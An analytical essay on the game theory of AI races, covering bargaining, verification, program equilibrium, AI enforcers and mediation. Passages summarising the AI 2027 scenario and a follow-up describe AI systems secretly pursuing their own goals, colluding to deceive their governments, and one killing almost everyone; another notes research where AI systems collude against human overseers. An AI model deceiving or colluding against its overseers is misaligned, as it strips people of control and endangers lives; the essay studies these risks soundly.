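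Fearon argues that rational states never face deadlock over war, because war destroys things. Avoiding it always saves something, and one side can compensate the other. The argument is weaker for delegation, which may create more than it destroys. In the example of A and B, suppose that racing brings each state an extra 10 through greater efficiency and causes it no losses. A would then expect 70 from racing and B would expect 50. No division of 100 could satisfy both, so an honest mediator would have no deal to find. If only one side gains from the race, its rival could still pay it to stop, as long as the rival loses more than the other side gains.

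Rivals may also be wrong about which game they are in. If Alder thinks it faces a prisoner's dilemma when it faces an assurance game, correcting this mistake could do more to help the rivals agree than any report about Birch.

### Is the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states are making this kind of mistake about artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who want the United States to race assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. Rivals might attack the project before it succeeds, the state might lose control of a system that can defeat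 armies, and if it kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the rest of the country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state should prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and should race only if it expects others to race.

Katzke and Futerman's table of scores seems to contain an error. Read in the usual order, it gives 2 to a state that holds back while its rival races, and 0 to the rival. A state would then do better by holding back whatever its rival did, but their text says it should race if its rival races. Swapping the two numbers makes the table fit the text. Each state then scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone scores 2 and its rival scores 0. With these scores, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. This supports their claim that verification could be far from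 perfect and still be enough.

Another of their examples requires much more confidence in the rival. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it builds, and would hold back only if it became more than 90% confident that China would not. Both examples are trust dilemmas, but an inspector who is right 80% of the time might be good enough in the earlier example and useless in this one.

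The game also changes if a state values victory for more than safety. Suppose it scores 10 if both states hold back, 12 if it alone controls superintelligence, and 0 if it loses control. With a 10% risk of losing control, racing against a state that holds back is worth 10.8 on average, so the state races and faces a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% risk, racing is worth 9.6, so the state prefers to hold back. Its preference switches at a risk of one in six. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They assume that the combined dangers are large enough to deter racing and that states want to survive more than they want to dominate.

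One of their three dangers may even appeal to the people who make the decision. If superintelligence let a small group overpower the rest of the country, most citizens would have reason to fear it, but a leader who expected to belong to that group might not.

Katzke and Futerman's assumption of a decisive military advantage also implies a severe commitment problem, because the winner's chance of prevailing in a later conflict would rise almost to 1, about as large a shift as Powell's model allows. They warn that a state that thought it was falling behind might attack while it still could. They doubt that any realistic promise would hold when a state's survival is at stake, and put their hopes instead in verification, which would have to reveal a breach early enough for the other side to respond.

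They expect superintelligence projects to be easy to distinguish from ordinary AI because such projects would need enormous data centres, although better algorithms or training spread over many sites could change this. But they think arms control for AI as a whole is unlikely to succeed, because AI's military and civilian uses look nearly the same and it will be embedded throughout society. Software that approves loans or recommends targets is ordinary AI, so their case for a trust dilemma offers little help with most competitive delegation.

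### When more information makes a race riskier

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams that race to build the first AI, each of which can go faster by neglecting safety. They expected the first AI to be so powerful that every team would badly want to win. In their model, more teams and greater enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger also grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

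An invented example, simpler than their model, shows how this can happen. Each of two laboratories is equally likely to be strong or weak. If they are equally strong and equally careful, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting corners lets a laboratory beat an equally strong rival that is careful, but never a stronger one. Each laboratory scores 100 if it wins safely, 40 if its rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. A laboratory that wins by cutting corners causes a disaster 25% of the time.

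If neither laboratory knows its own strength or its rival's, both can stay careful, and each expects to score 70. A laboratory that cut corners alone would raise its chance of winning from 50% to 75%, but the risk of disaster would lower its expected score to about 66. Now suppose an honest forecaster tells both laboratories how strong each one is. If one is stronger, it will win whether or not either cuts corners, so neither gains by doing so. If they are equal, a laboratory that cuts corners alone is certain to win, and its expected score rises from 70 to 75, so both cut corners. Since they are equally strong half the time, the forecaster raises the overall risk of disaster from zero to 12.5%.

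If cutting corners causes a disaster only 10% of the time, the same forecaster makes the race safer. Both laboratories would cut corners even without the forecast, because a laboratory that does so alone raises its expected score from 70 to about 78, and the risk of disaster would be 10%. With the forecast, they cut corners only when they are equally strong, which reduces the risk to 5%. If the laboratories were such enemies that each thought a rival's victory was as bad as a disaster, both would cut corners without any forecast, even at the 25% risk.

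Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied this question for states racing to introduce a powerful and dangerous military technology. They compared races in which nobody knows the states' capabilities, each state knows only its own, or everyone knows them all. They found that revealing rivals' capabilities lowers the risk when states discover they are far apart, because they then compete less, as the unequal laboratories did, but raises it when they discover they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance makes a larger difference to the chance of winning. The race between the two laboratories was as decisive as possible, since the slightest lead guaranteed victory.

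Being behind can also restrain the weaker rival, even without an agreement. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, if the laggard is not very capable or the two states are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not deploy unless it catches up with the leader. A leader that overestimated the laggard's abilities might therefore take risks to stay ahead of a rival that was not going to deploy.

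These models suggest limiting what an AI inspector reports. Each rival needs to know whether the other has kept its commitments, but learning exactly how capable the other is might make both less careful. Rivals could ask the inspector to report only breaches. They would have to decide this before knowing whether they are far apart in capability, and if they are, they would lose the benefit of learning it.

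### Firms and states

Firms can solve some commitment problems that states cannot. Powell compares a deal between rivals to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of a lawsuit as long as the loser cannot ignore the result. If Alder's new software will raise its chance of dominating the market from 0.6 to 0.95, Alder can sign a contract today that guarantees its rival Birch a share next year, and Birch can sue if Alder doesn't pay. States have no court to enforce such a deal. Firms do, but it will not enforce a contract between competitors that breaks competition law.

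Courts can also help with private information. Fearon notes that economists explain failed lawsuit settlements much as he explains war, by what each side privately knows about the strength of its case. But a judge can order a firm to produce its documents. A court could give an AI inspector of rival firms the same kind of access, whereas an inspector of rival armies would need the armies' permission.

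Compensation is also easier between firms, which can pay in cash or shares. States once made similar deals. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and European princes often traded land. Fearon says that nationalism has made such bargains much harder for leaders to defend at home. A state might find it equally hard to justify paying a rival to slow down the rival's AI industry.

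The consequences of failure are also worse for states. A firm that loses may go bankrupt, but its investors probably own other shares and its staff can look for other jobs. *AI race*, a reference article on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that a race between governments could make the world less stable and a war between great powers more likely.

In both cases, the people who negotiate may want something different from those they represent. Powell describes a government that fights because victory would keep it in office, even though the country would do better by settling. Suppose A's leaders enjoy 80% of whatever A gets if they stay in office and 20% if they lose it. A settlement gives them an even chance of staying, so on average it is worth half of A's share to them. If they race and win, they are certain to stay. Racing is then worth 48 to them (a 60% chance of 80), or 33 if they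 bear the whole cost of 15 themselves. In that case they will reject any deal that gives A less than 66, although A as a whole would gain from any deal above 45. B will concede at most 75, so the range of possible deals shrinks from 30 to 9. Chief executives who expect to lose their jobs if they slow down may bargain in the same way. They would have little reason to ask an honest adviser whether a settlement would be better for the company.

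## Models of how an agreement is kept

Rivals that reach a deal must repeatedly decide whether to keep it. For states, the usual reason to keep a restraint agreement is that the other side would find out about a breach and respond. Davidson relied on this when he argued that repeated dealings allow stable cooperation. The threat of a response works only if the other side would find out in time to do something about the breach.

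### How soon a breach must come to light

Suppose that states A and B face a prisoner's dilemma every month. A state scores R in a month when both hold back, P when both race, and T (for temptation) when it races and the other holds back, with T > R > P. Each state values a point next month at d points now, and d is less than 1 because the state is impatient or the relationship may end first. The other state discovers a secret breach after k months and then races forever, a response game theorists call a grim trigger. The cheat's best response is to keep racing too.

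A score of x every month forever is worth x/(1 − d) today, so keeping the agreement is worth R/(1 − d). Breaking it brings T for k months and P in every month after that, which is worth (T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k)/(1 − d). A state will keep the agreement if R is at least T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k, which rearranges to:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

The fraction on the right compares what a cheating state gains each month before discovery with how far its monthly score falls afterwards. The term on the left is the weight the state now gives to the month when retaliation starts, and it shrinks as the delay grows.

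If T is 5, R is 3, P is 1 and d is 0.9, the fraction is 0.5 and keeping the agreement is worth 30.

| Months before discovery | d^k | Value of breaking the deal | Does the deal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.73 | 20.8 | Yes |
| 6 | 0.53 | 28.7 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.9 | No |
| 12 | 0.28 | 38.7 | No |

An honest AI inspector would help by shortening the delay. A deal that would fail with only yearly visits from human inspectors could hold if an AI inspector read the records every day. But the inspector has no effect on d, which reflects how much a leader cares about later months. A leader who expects to leave office soon, or who expects AI to upset everything within a year, cares less about them. If d is 0.8, the deal cannot survive a delay of more than three months.

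Frequent inspections can deter cheating even if each one is quite unreliable. Suppose each month of cheating carries the same chance of discovery, and retaliation starts the month after discovery. With d at 0.9, a monthly chance of one in nine is enough to deter cheating. The average breach would then last nine months, longer than the fixed limit of six, but the cheating side would also risk early discovery, which would hurt it most.

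False alarms can do more damage. If an inspector wrongly reports a breach in 5% of months, permanent retaliation will end a faithfully kept agreement after 20 months on average. The threat of permanent retaliation is also hard to believe, because carrying it out hurts the state that retaliates. Milder retaliation may be enough. With a delay of three months, a state still wouldn't gain by cheating if both states raced for five months after a breach and then returned to restraint.

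All this assumes that B can still hurt A after discovering the breach. If A wins the race for good by cheating, it goes on scoring 5 whatever B does. P in the condition then has to be replaced with A's score after discovery. Once that score is as high as R, the fraction reaches 1, while d^k is below 1 for a delay of even one month, so no delay is short enough and B would have to prevent the breach. Even if victory isn't certain, A will cheat under a three-month delay if it has more than about a 31% chance of gaining a permanent lead before B finds out. A breach that gives A a smaller advantage also weakens B's retaliation, because it shifts power towards A, as in Powell's model.

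A known finishing date can also undermine an agreement. If both states know that somebody will complete the decisive system in month 20, neither can later punish a breach made in that month, so both will race in it. Neither then has a reason to hold back in month 19, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Uncertainty about the date protects the agreement, so an honest and accurate forecast of when the race will end could destroy it.

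### Programs that read each other's code

Rivals could rely less on retaliation if they could bind themselves at the outset. But if only A irrevocably commits to holding back, B scores 5 by racing. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) points out that no one-sided commitment brings about mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma. Each rival needs to commit to holding back on the condition that the other does too.

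In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how computer programs could make such a commitment. Each player hands its decision to a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes his solution as a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both score 3. If one player switches to a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched scores at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, even if they will never meet again. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the program itself to earlier work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988.

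Tennenholtz also proved a broader theorem. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) summarises it, programs can sustain any possible outcome of the game that gives each player at least as much as they could secure for themselves. The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes the players will reach. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual defection is still one of them, because a player facing a program that always defects has no reason to cooperate.

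Requiring identical code makes the arrangement fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) observes that two programs will defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Researchers have therefore designed programs that look for a proof of what the other program will do. One of them cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a length limit, that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two copies of this program will both find the proof and cooperate if the limit is generous enough, even though each copy's choice depends on the other's.

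A more trusting program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when it meets the suspicious program, with the same limit on proofs, it cooperates and the suspicious one defects, because neither finds a proof and each falls back on its default. Rivals writing an agreement face a similar choice of default. If A must keep its restraint until somebody proves that B has cheated, B can gain from any breach that is hard to prove.

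These theorems assume that the code a player reveals is the code that makes the decision, but a rival may have no way to confirm this. They also assume that the player cannot overrule or replace its program. To solve its commitment problem with B this way, A would have to be unable to rewrite the program next year, after its chance of winning had risen.

Duclaux and colleagues also examined cases where each side learns only part of what the other's program will do. If each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to its rival but takes whatever action the player wants, the stable outcomes are exactly those of the original game, so both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Testing an AI system's behaviour leaves room for such a swap, because the system may behave well on every test and differently elsewhere. In the researchers' simulations of the prisoner's dilemma,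 more transparency made more cooperation possible.

Today's AI systems fit the theory badly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies* uses language models to judge what another program's code means, which is more practical than searching for a proof but gives no guarantee. A neural network's behaviour also depends on a vast number of learned values that people cannot read like ordinary code. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* compares the problem to reading brains. Nobody could predict what a salamander will do next from a snapshot of its brain, even though that brain is far smaller than a human's. A system that redesigned itself to be easy to read might still have secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand.

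### Revealing secrets only to a committed rival

Program equilibrium leaves out private information, which Fearon thought was a major cause of war. DiGiovanni and Clifton added it. In their main example, Country 1 offers to split a territory with Country 2 without knowing whether Country 2's army is weak or strong. If Country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, and a strong Country 2 goes to war. Country 2 could prevent this by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover which of two places is its weak point.

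A made-up example shows why Country 2 might refuse an inspection. Suppose Country 1 would gain 10 from a surprise attack on Country 2's weak point and lose 20 from attacking the wrong place. If it has an even chance of guessing right, an attack is worth −5 on average, so it doesn't attack. Once an inspection reveals the weak point, an attack is worth 10. A strong Country 2 may therefore prefer to keep its strength secret and fight over the territory.

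DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is a device that discloses its owner's secrets only if the other side's device is committed to disclosing in return and carrying out the agreed deal. Country 2's device would reveal the army's strength and the weak point only to a device that was bound to offer the agreed split and leave the weak point alone. If Country 1 submitted any other device, Country 2's would reveal nothing and punish Country 1.

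They proved that such devices can sustain any possible outcome in which every player, whatever its secret, expects at least as much as it could get while the others punished it. These include every efficient outcome of that kind, meaning one where no player could do better without another doing worse. Without verifiable disclosure, the deal must also ensure that no player gains by lying about its secret, and sometimes no efficient deal does.

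The devices in this proof recognise only their exact partners, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also designed programs that decide whether to cooperate based on each other's behaviour. Each program simulates the others, and with a small probability it cooperates without checking, which stops the simulations from going on forever. This lets a cheat gain a little, at most about 2% of the game's largest payoff if the probability is 1%.

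Both theorems assume that a player may withhold private information but cannot disclose false information. Honest AI could satisfy this assumption if the rival had proof that the AI was honest. The theorems also assume that the devices control what the players do afterwards, which an AI that only reports cannot do. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe their result as an ideal that neither human institutions nor AI systems can yet meet. They note that systems trained separately may not understand each other's commitments unless their developers cooperate.

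Showing a rival the code could itself reveal the secrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest putting copies of both AI systems in a secure box, where they can read each other fully but cannot act outside it. The copies report only the devices' decisions, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything the other side withheld.

### Giving AI the power to enforce

A speculative 2026 essay develops an idea from Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, about the "Thucydides trap", in which a declining power fights a rising one while it still can. The essayist thinks that one country may outgrow all the others. If that doesn't happen and the outcome of competition remains uncertain, rivals could have their AI systems negotiate a settlement and then give AI control of their weapons. Such an AI might come with strong guarantees that it would follow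 specified rules indefinitely, which no human institution can offer. A rising power could then credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

The American states and the members of the European Union are imperfect precedents. Both groups handed powers to a common authority, but the American states later fought a civil war, and EU members still command their own armies.

According to the essay, the plan requires that AI systems can construct such a deal and that people trust them, and neither is certain. Examining a system's internal values doesn't reveal how it will behave, someone could subtly sabotage a jointly trained system, and every method of checking needs to be checked itself. The essayist replies that rivals need only enough verification to make the deal better than the alternative. They could jointly train the enforcer, inspect each other's systems or put the systems in joint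 custody. Leaders will already depend on AI to run their armies and economies, so they may trust its advice to accept the deal.

Rivals might accept an enforcer they do not fully trust. In the earlier bargaining example, A expects 45 from racing and B expects 25. Suppose an enforced settlement would give them 60 and 40, but a treacherous enforcer would leave both with nothing. A should accept if the chance of treachery is below 25%, and B if it is below 37.5%. If A would also lose another 100 through treachery that racing would not put at risk, such as the lives of its citizens, A's limit falls to about 9%. A leader who ignored those lives would still accept any risk below 25%, a much higher limit than the citizens would accept.

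The essayist concedes that the settlement would serve whoever held power at the time, and could lock in bad goals. If the AI systems were loyal to political leaders personally, the leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else and make that permanent. Small agreements might also grow quickly into comprehensive ones. The essayist doesn't know when any of this would become feasible, and admits that one country might gain a decisive advantage first. A commenter objected that rising stakes could make the uncertainty intolerable and lead to war, so the essayist needs to show that AI will improve coordination faster than it raises the danger.

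An AI enforcer is itself a large delegation, and the rivals would have to decide whether to make it reversible. If either state could switch the enforcer off, it could do so just before breaking the deal. If neither could, nobody could correct a mistake, and humans would have lost control in the permanent sense that *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes. The states could require joint consent for a shutdown, but whichever state benefited from the mistake could refuse.

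They could also give the AI less power. *Commitment and credibility* proposes a jointly built arbiter that judges whether a party means to keep a commitment but doesn't punish anyone. If several AI systems of similar ability built it together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it. The arbiter would probably need far more computing power than the systems it judged, perhaps so much that running it would cost more than the agreements were worth. The parties would also have to enforce agreements themselves by retaliating against each other.

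### The treaty system in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a jointly built enforcer in detail. In one of its two endings, the United States and China have both handed much of their military build-up to superintelligent AI by 2029. Neither country realises that its system has goals of its own. The two systems propose replacing themselves with a successor, Consensus-1, meant to make both countries flourish. They design it and its hardware together. International monitors watch the United States replace the chips that ran its old system.

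The deal is a sham, because the systems have reached a compromise between their own goals and built Consensus-1 to carry it out. Consensus-1 waits until it is sure of success, then kills almost everyone in 2030.

The monitors could confirm that the United States had changed its chips, but nobody could confirm what Consensus-1's goals were. Joint design was meant to protect each country from sabotage by the other's AI, which works only while the two AI systems have different goals, as their governments do. It fails if both systems gain by deceiving both governments. The arbiter in *Commitment and credibility* has the same weakness. Duclaux and colleagues study transparency between AI systems for this reason. In their intended application, the systems cooperate by colluding against their human overseers, so the transparency that helps two rivals' systems trust each other could also help them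 collude.

The story is an illustration and gives no evidence about how likely such a betrayal is. Its account of superhuman strategy is admittedly guesswork. It also suggests that jointly built treaty systems could work well once researchers know how to align superintelligence, since a developer who can make a system follow a specification can make it follow a treaty. If a country broke the deal during the changeover, with 30% of its infrastructure running the new system, it would have to fight that 30% as well as its rival.

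In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, a later scenario from people connected to the same project, three AI systems design Consensus-1, which enforces an arms control treaty. One of the three is loyal to the United States. The other two demand three-quarters of the resources of outer space, and all three agree to build this secretly into Consensus-1. The loyal system tells the White House everything, but the others tell their host governments only about the treaty. The honest AI therefore informs only its own government, and the other governments don't know what they have signed.

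### Hardware limits and threats of retaliation

Rivals might not need an AI enforcer if they could limit the hardware instead. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, would ban steps towards superintelligence and allow some AI infrastructure only under international supervision. Parties would also have to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the treaty from doing what it bans.

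A hardware limit can prevent a breach, so it doesn't rely on the fear of later punishment. This matters most when a single breach could win the race. But the limits may be slow and disruptive to introduce. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, the world needs nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first few months, governments shut down about 90% of the computing power used for AI and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. They also have to hope that less than 5% of all AI computing power is hidden. Once auditors can use tamper-resistant devices on the servers to confirm that nobody is training AI there, governments restore the connections and the data centres gradually come back online.

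Inspectors would struggle to enforce a finer distinction. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* contrasts chips with uranium, whose enrichment level shows whether it is fit for a power station or a bomb. A chip does not show as clearly whether its owner has used it for a permitted purpose, and it would reveal even less about whether an officer or a bank manager had approved the system's decision. Hardware limits therefore suit a ban on training powerful systems better than a promise to keep humans in charge of ordinary ones.

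States can use threats of retaliation to back any promise whose breach the other side can detect, and these threats need no new chips. A state could threaten to resume racing, though this is useless against a rival that has already won. It could also threaten to sabotage the rival's project before it succeeds. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* reports the view of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and others that fear of domination could lead to "mutually assured AI malfunction", a term modelled on nuclear "mutually assured destruction". The article calls this a deeply uneasy balance that could escalate into war. A state might attack a harmless data centre because it couldn't tell what the chips were doing, so better inspection would make sabotage less likely to start a war by mistake.

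*AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* proposes combining the two methods. An international body would control access to computing power and powerful models, while states would keep their own means of stopping dangerous activity, from collective off-switches to unilateral intervention in extreme cases. These powers are meant partly to stop the body from becoming a tyrant, which is the main danger of a single AI enforcer, but they would also give each state the means to attack a body that is doing its job.

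Hardware limits can make retaliation more useful even if they cannot prevent every breach. If a secret project could win the race in two months and the other side needed three to discover it, retaliation would come too late. If limits on the connections between chips stretched the project to ten months, the other side would have seven months to respond after discovering it.

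## Models and statistical studies of mediation

Rivals that would never give their weapons to an enforcer may still accept a mediator. A mediator without power can only change what the rivals believe about each other, and political scientists and economists have studied when it can do so.

### Why a mediator that wants peace may not be believed

In the earlier example of states A and B, A thought there was a 70% chance that racing would cost B 35 rather than 15. It therefore demanded 95 of the income instead of a safe 75, which left a 30% chance of a race.

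Suppose a mediator has studied B and formed an opinion about whether its cost is high or low, and such opinions are right 70% of the time. If the mediator reports its opinion truthfully and A believes it, A demands 95 when it hears that B's cost is high and 75 when it hears that the cost is low. The states then race only if B's cost is low and the mediator thinks it is high, which has a 9% chance of happening.

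In *Which Side Are You On?*, a 2002 working paper published as a journal article in 2003, Kydd argues that a mediator who only wants to prevent conflict cannot do so. If the mediator thinks B's cost is high and says so, A demands 95, with about a 16% chance of a race because the mediator may be wrong. If it says the cost is low, A demands 75 and B is sure to accept. The mediator therefore says "low" whatever it thinks. A can work this out, so it ignores the mediator and demands 95, and the chance of a race returns to 30%.

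A has reason to listen when a mediator on its side advises it to settle for 75, because that mediator would prefer A to get 95 if B will accept it. Suppose the mediator values A's income as much as A does. In this example, it will report truthfully if it also counts a race as a loss of between about 5 and 94 points. If it counts the loss as larger, it will always say "low", like the mediator that only wants peace. If it counts the loss as smaller, it will urge A to demand 95 even when it thinks B will refuse. A mediator on B's side always wants A to demand less, so A has no reason to believe it.

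Kydd illustrates the argument with two wars. In 1982, after Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, who sympathized with Britain, tried to convince Argentina's leaders that Britain would fight. General Galtieri replied to Haig's envoy, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milošević to give way over Kosovo, partly by warning him to take the threat of a NATO invasion seriously. Milošević could believe the warning because Russia was sympathetic to Serbia. But NATO had also been bombing Serbia for months by then, and the bombing may have influenced Milošević more than Chernomyrdin did.

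Kydd argues that B may choose not to veto a mediator who favours A, because if only states with a high cost refused, refusing would reveal the weakness they wanted to hide. B will therefore accept if people generally take refusal as a sign of weakness, and refuse if they take it as a sign of strength.

Even a truthful mediator can make conflict more likely. If A had thought the two costs equally likely, it would have demanded only 75 and there would have been no race. A mediator whose opinions were right 70% of the time would sometimes encourage A to demand 95, raising the chance of a race from zero to 15%. Kydd thinks this is uncommon in practice, because outsiders usually step in when one side refuses to make concessions.

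### Whether an AI that cannot lie escapes the argument

Kydd's argument depends on what a mediator gains by lying. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd 2006) explicitly states his assumption that mediators have no intrinsic commitment to honesty. If A knew that an AI mediator asserted only what it believed, A could rely on its report even if the AI cared only about preventing a race. The chance of a race would then be 9%.

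However, A would need to know more than that the AI never lies. If its developers had rewarded it during training whenever talks ended in agreement, the AI might sincerely believe that most states are more willing to fight than they are, because a mediator with that belief gets more agreements. A test for lying would not detect this, since the AI would be reporting its real opinion. The AI might also comment on B's cost only when it thought the cost was low. A could interpret silence correctly only if it was sure that the AI had an opinion.

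Kydd suggests that a mediator who wants to be hired again might tell the truth to protect its reputation. But mediation produces little evidence of whether the mediator was honest. If A demands 75 and B accepts, nobody learns whether B would have accepted 95. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues argue in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation* that democracies are more credible mediators because their media are more likely to expose a deception. Rivals could test an AI in thousands of invented disputes where they know the right answer, which they can't do with a human mediator. But the AI might behave differently in a real dispute.

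AI might help more with another difficulty that Kydd describes. To be useful to A, a mediator has to know a lot about B, but people who know B well often come to sympathise with it. Haig could judge British intentions because of his long association with British officials, which was also why Argentina distrusted him. An AI could perhaps learn about B without coming to sympathise with it.

### Mediators who know only what the parties tell them

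Kydd assumes that the mediator has its own information about B. If the mediator has to ask B, its honesty gives B a reason to claim a low cost, whether or not this is true, because B knows that A will believe the mediator.

In *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) proved that in a broad class of crises, no mediator can solve this problem. Their proof allows the mediator to have any preferences and hold any number of public or private meetings. It assumes that each side's secret is its own cost of fighting, that either side can reject a settlement and fight, and that the mediator has no information of its own and no rewards or punishments to offer. Mediation can then produce exactly the same outcomes as direct talks. B might confide in a mediator whom A would not believe, because the truth could do B no harm, but that mediator could not help them. Proof that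 an AI mediator was honest would give A reason to believe it, and would therefore make B less willing to tell it the truth.

The mediator needs another source of information. During a crisis between India and Pakistan in 1990, the American official Robert Gates gave both governments findings from US intelligence and war games, and told them that neither would gain from a war. An AI mediator could run similar simulations, or receive reports from an AI inspector. But B would have reason to keep the inspector out if its cost were high.

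### What a mediator gains by keeping secrets

Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, found that a mediator with no information of its own can help when neither rival knows how strong the other is. In their model, two countries dispute a prize, and each is either strong or weak. The mediator hears from each in private and then proposes a division of the prize, which either country can reject.

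The following figures apply their formulas to an invented case. The prize is worth 100, war reduces it to 80, and each country has an even chance of being strong. If the countries are equally strong, each expects 40 from a war. If they are unequal, the strong one expects 64 and the weak one 16. The mediator that gives the best chance of peace follows this rule:

| What the countries report | What the mediator does |
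|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 64–36 in favour of the strong country (69% of the time) or 50–50 (31%) |
| Both strong | Proposes 50–50 (43% of the time) or quits, which leads to war (57%) |

A strong country that knew its rival was weak would reject a 50–50 split, because it could expect 64 from fighting. But the mediator also proposes the same split to two strong countries, so a strong country that receives this proposal can infer only that there is about a 42% chance its rival is weak. At those odds it expects 50 from a war, so it has no reason to refuse.

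A weak country could claim to be strong in the hope of a better offer. But if its rival really is strong, the mediator will probably quit, and the weak country can expect only 16 from the war that follows. The mediator quits just often enough that a weak country gains nothing by bluffing.

With the mediator, the chance of peace is 86%. An arbitrator who could force the countries to accept its decisions would do no better. It would give a strong country about 60 against a weak one, the same as the strong country's average from the mediator. Hörner and colleagues proved that the mediator and the arbitrator always have the same chance of preventing war in their model. In direct talks the chance of peace would be 79%, because a strong country would always find out when its rival was weak and insist on 64. A weak country would then gain more by bluffing, so talks between two strong countries would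 have to break down more often to deter it.

An AI that mediated like this would have to be honest without being fully candid. When it proposes 50–50 to a strong country, it may know that the rival is weak, which is what the strong country would most like to know. It need not lie, since it can tell both countries the rule beforehand. But if either asks about the other's strength, it must always refuse to answer, because refusing only when the rival was weak would reveal the weakness. The countries therefore need some way to confirm that the AI follows the rule without learning what it has heard.

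The mediator must also be willing to quit. Once two countries have truthfully said that they are strong, both would accept a 50–50 split, and a mediator that wanted peace would be tempted to propose it. If countries expected it to do so, weak ones would claim to be strong. Hörner and colleagues conclude that a mediator that cannot commit to quitting is no more effective than direct talks. Software could commit to quitting more easily than a diplomat could, but this would achieve little if the countries could start again with another mediator.

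This result differs from Fey and Ramsay's because the secret is of a different kind. Keeping A uncertain about B's strength can make A accept less, because B's strength affects what A can expect from a war, while B's cost of fighting does not. A confidential AI mediator might therefore help rivals who are unsure which of them would win a race to delegate. It would do less for rivals who are unsure how much the other fears losing human control, unless it had its own evidence.

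Rivals may not know how much a settlement is worth to them. Gottardi and Mezzetti (2024), in *Shuttle Diplomacy*, model a mediator who goes back and forth between the parties, privately helping each learn its value while proposing terms. They show that this process can always reach an efficient settlement, whereas a single round of mediation cannot.

### How the prospect of talks affects arming

The prospect of negotiating can affect how strong countries choose to be beforehand. Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, added a stage to the model in which each country secretly decides whether to arm. They found that direct talks can make war more likely overall, even though such talks make it less likely between countries whose strength is already fixed.

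Suppose that a country in the previous example must give up 9 points to arm and become strong. Without talks, each country arms with a probability of 50%, and war breaks out only if both have armed, so the chance of war is 25%. An armed country faces a 50% risk of war, and at that risk arming is exactly as good as staying weak. If talks let some pairs of armed countries settle, arming becomes more attractive, so more countries arm until an armed country again faces a 50% risk of war. If 56% of countries now arm, the overall chance of war is 28% (56% times 50%).

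Confidential mediation avoids this problem. Without talks, being strong is worth 9 points more than being weak. With the mediator described above, the advantage falls to about 7 points, because weak countries do better and strong countries do no better. Meirowitz and colleagues show that the rule that best discourages weak countries from pretending to be strong also gives them the least reason to become strong. Their mediator does not need the power to prevent arming. They leave open whether inspections that made arming easier to observe would increase or reduce it.

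If states expect talks about AI to go well, they might similarly build up their AI systems in secret beforehand. The model suggests that rivals should agree on a confidential mediator before they decide how much to build.

### Statistical studies

Mediation is common enough to study statistically. Hörner and colleagues cite data showing that mediators took part in 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46% of those after 1989. Single states made up less than a third of these mediators.

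In 1996 William Dixon examined more than 600 disputes between states and found that those with mediation were less likely to escalate and more likely to end peacefully. Fey and Ramsay reanalysed his data, distinguishing between mediators who only passed on information and those who did more. They found that passing on information had no significant effect on the chance of ending a dispute when the mediator had no information source of its own. This fits their theorem, although there may be an effect too small to detect in these data.

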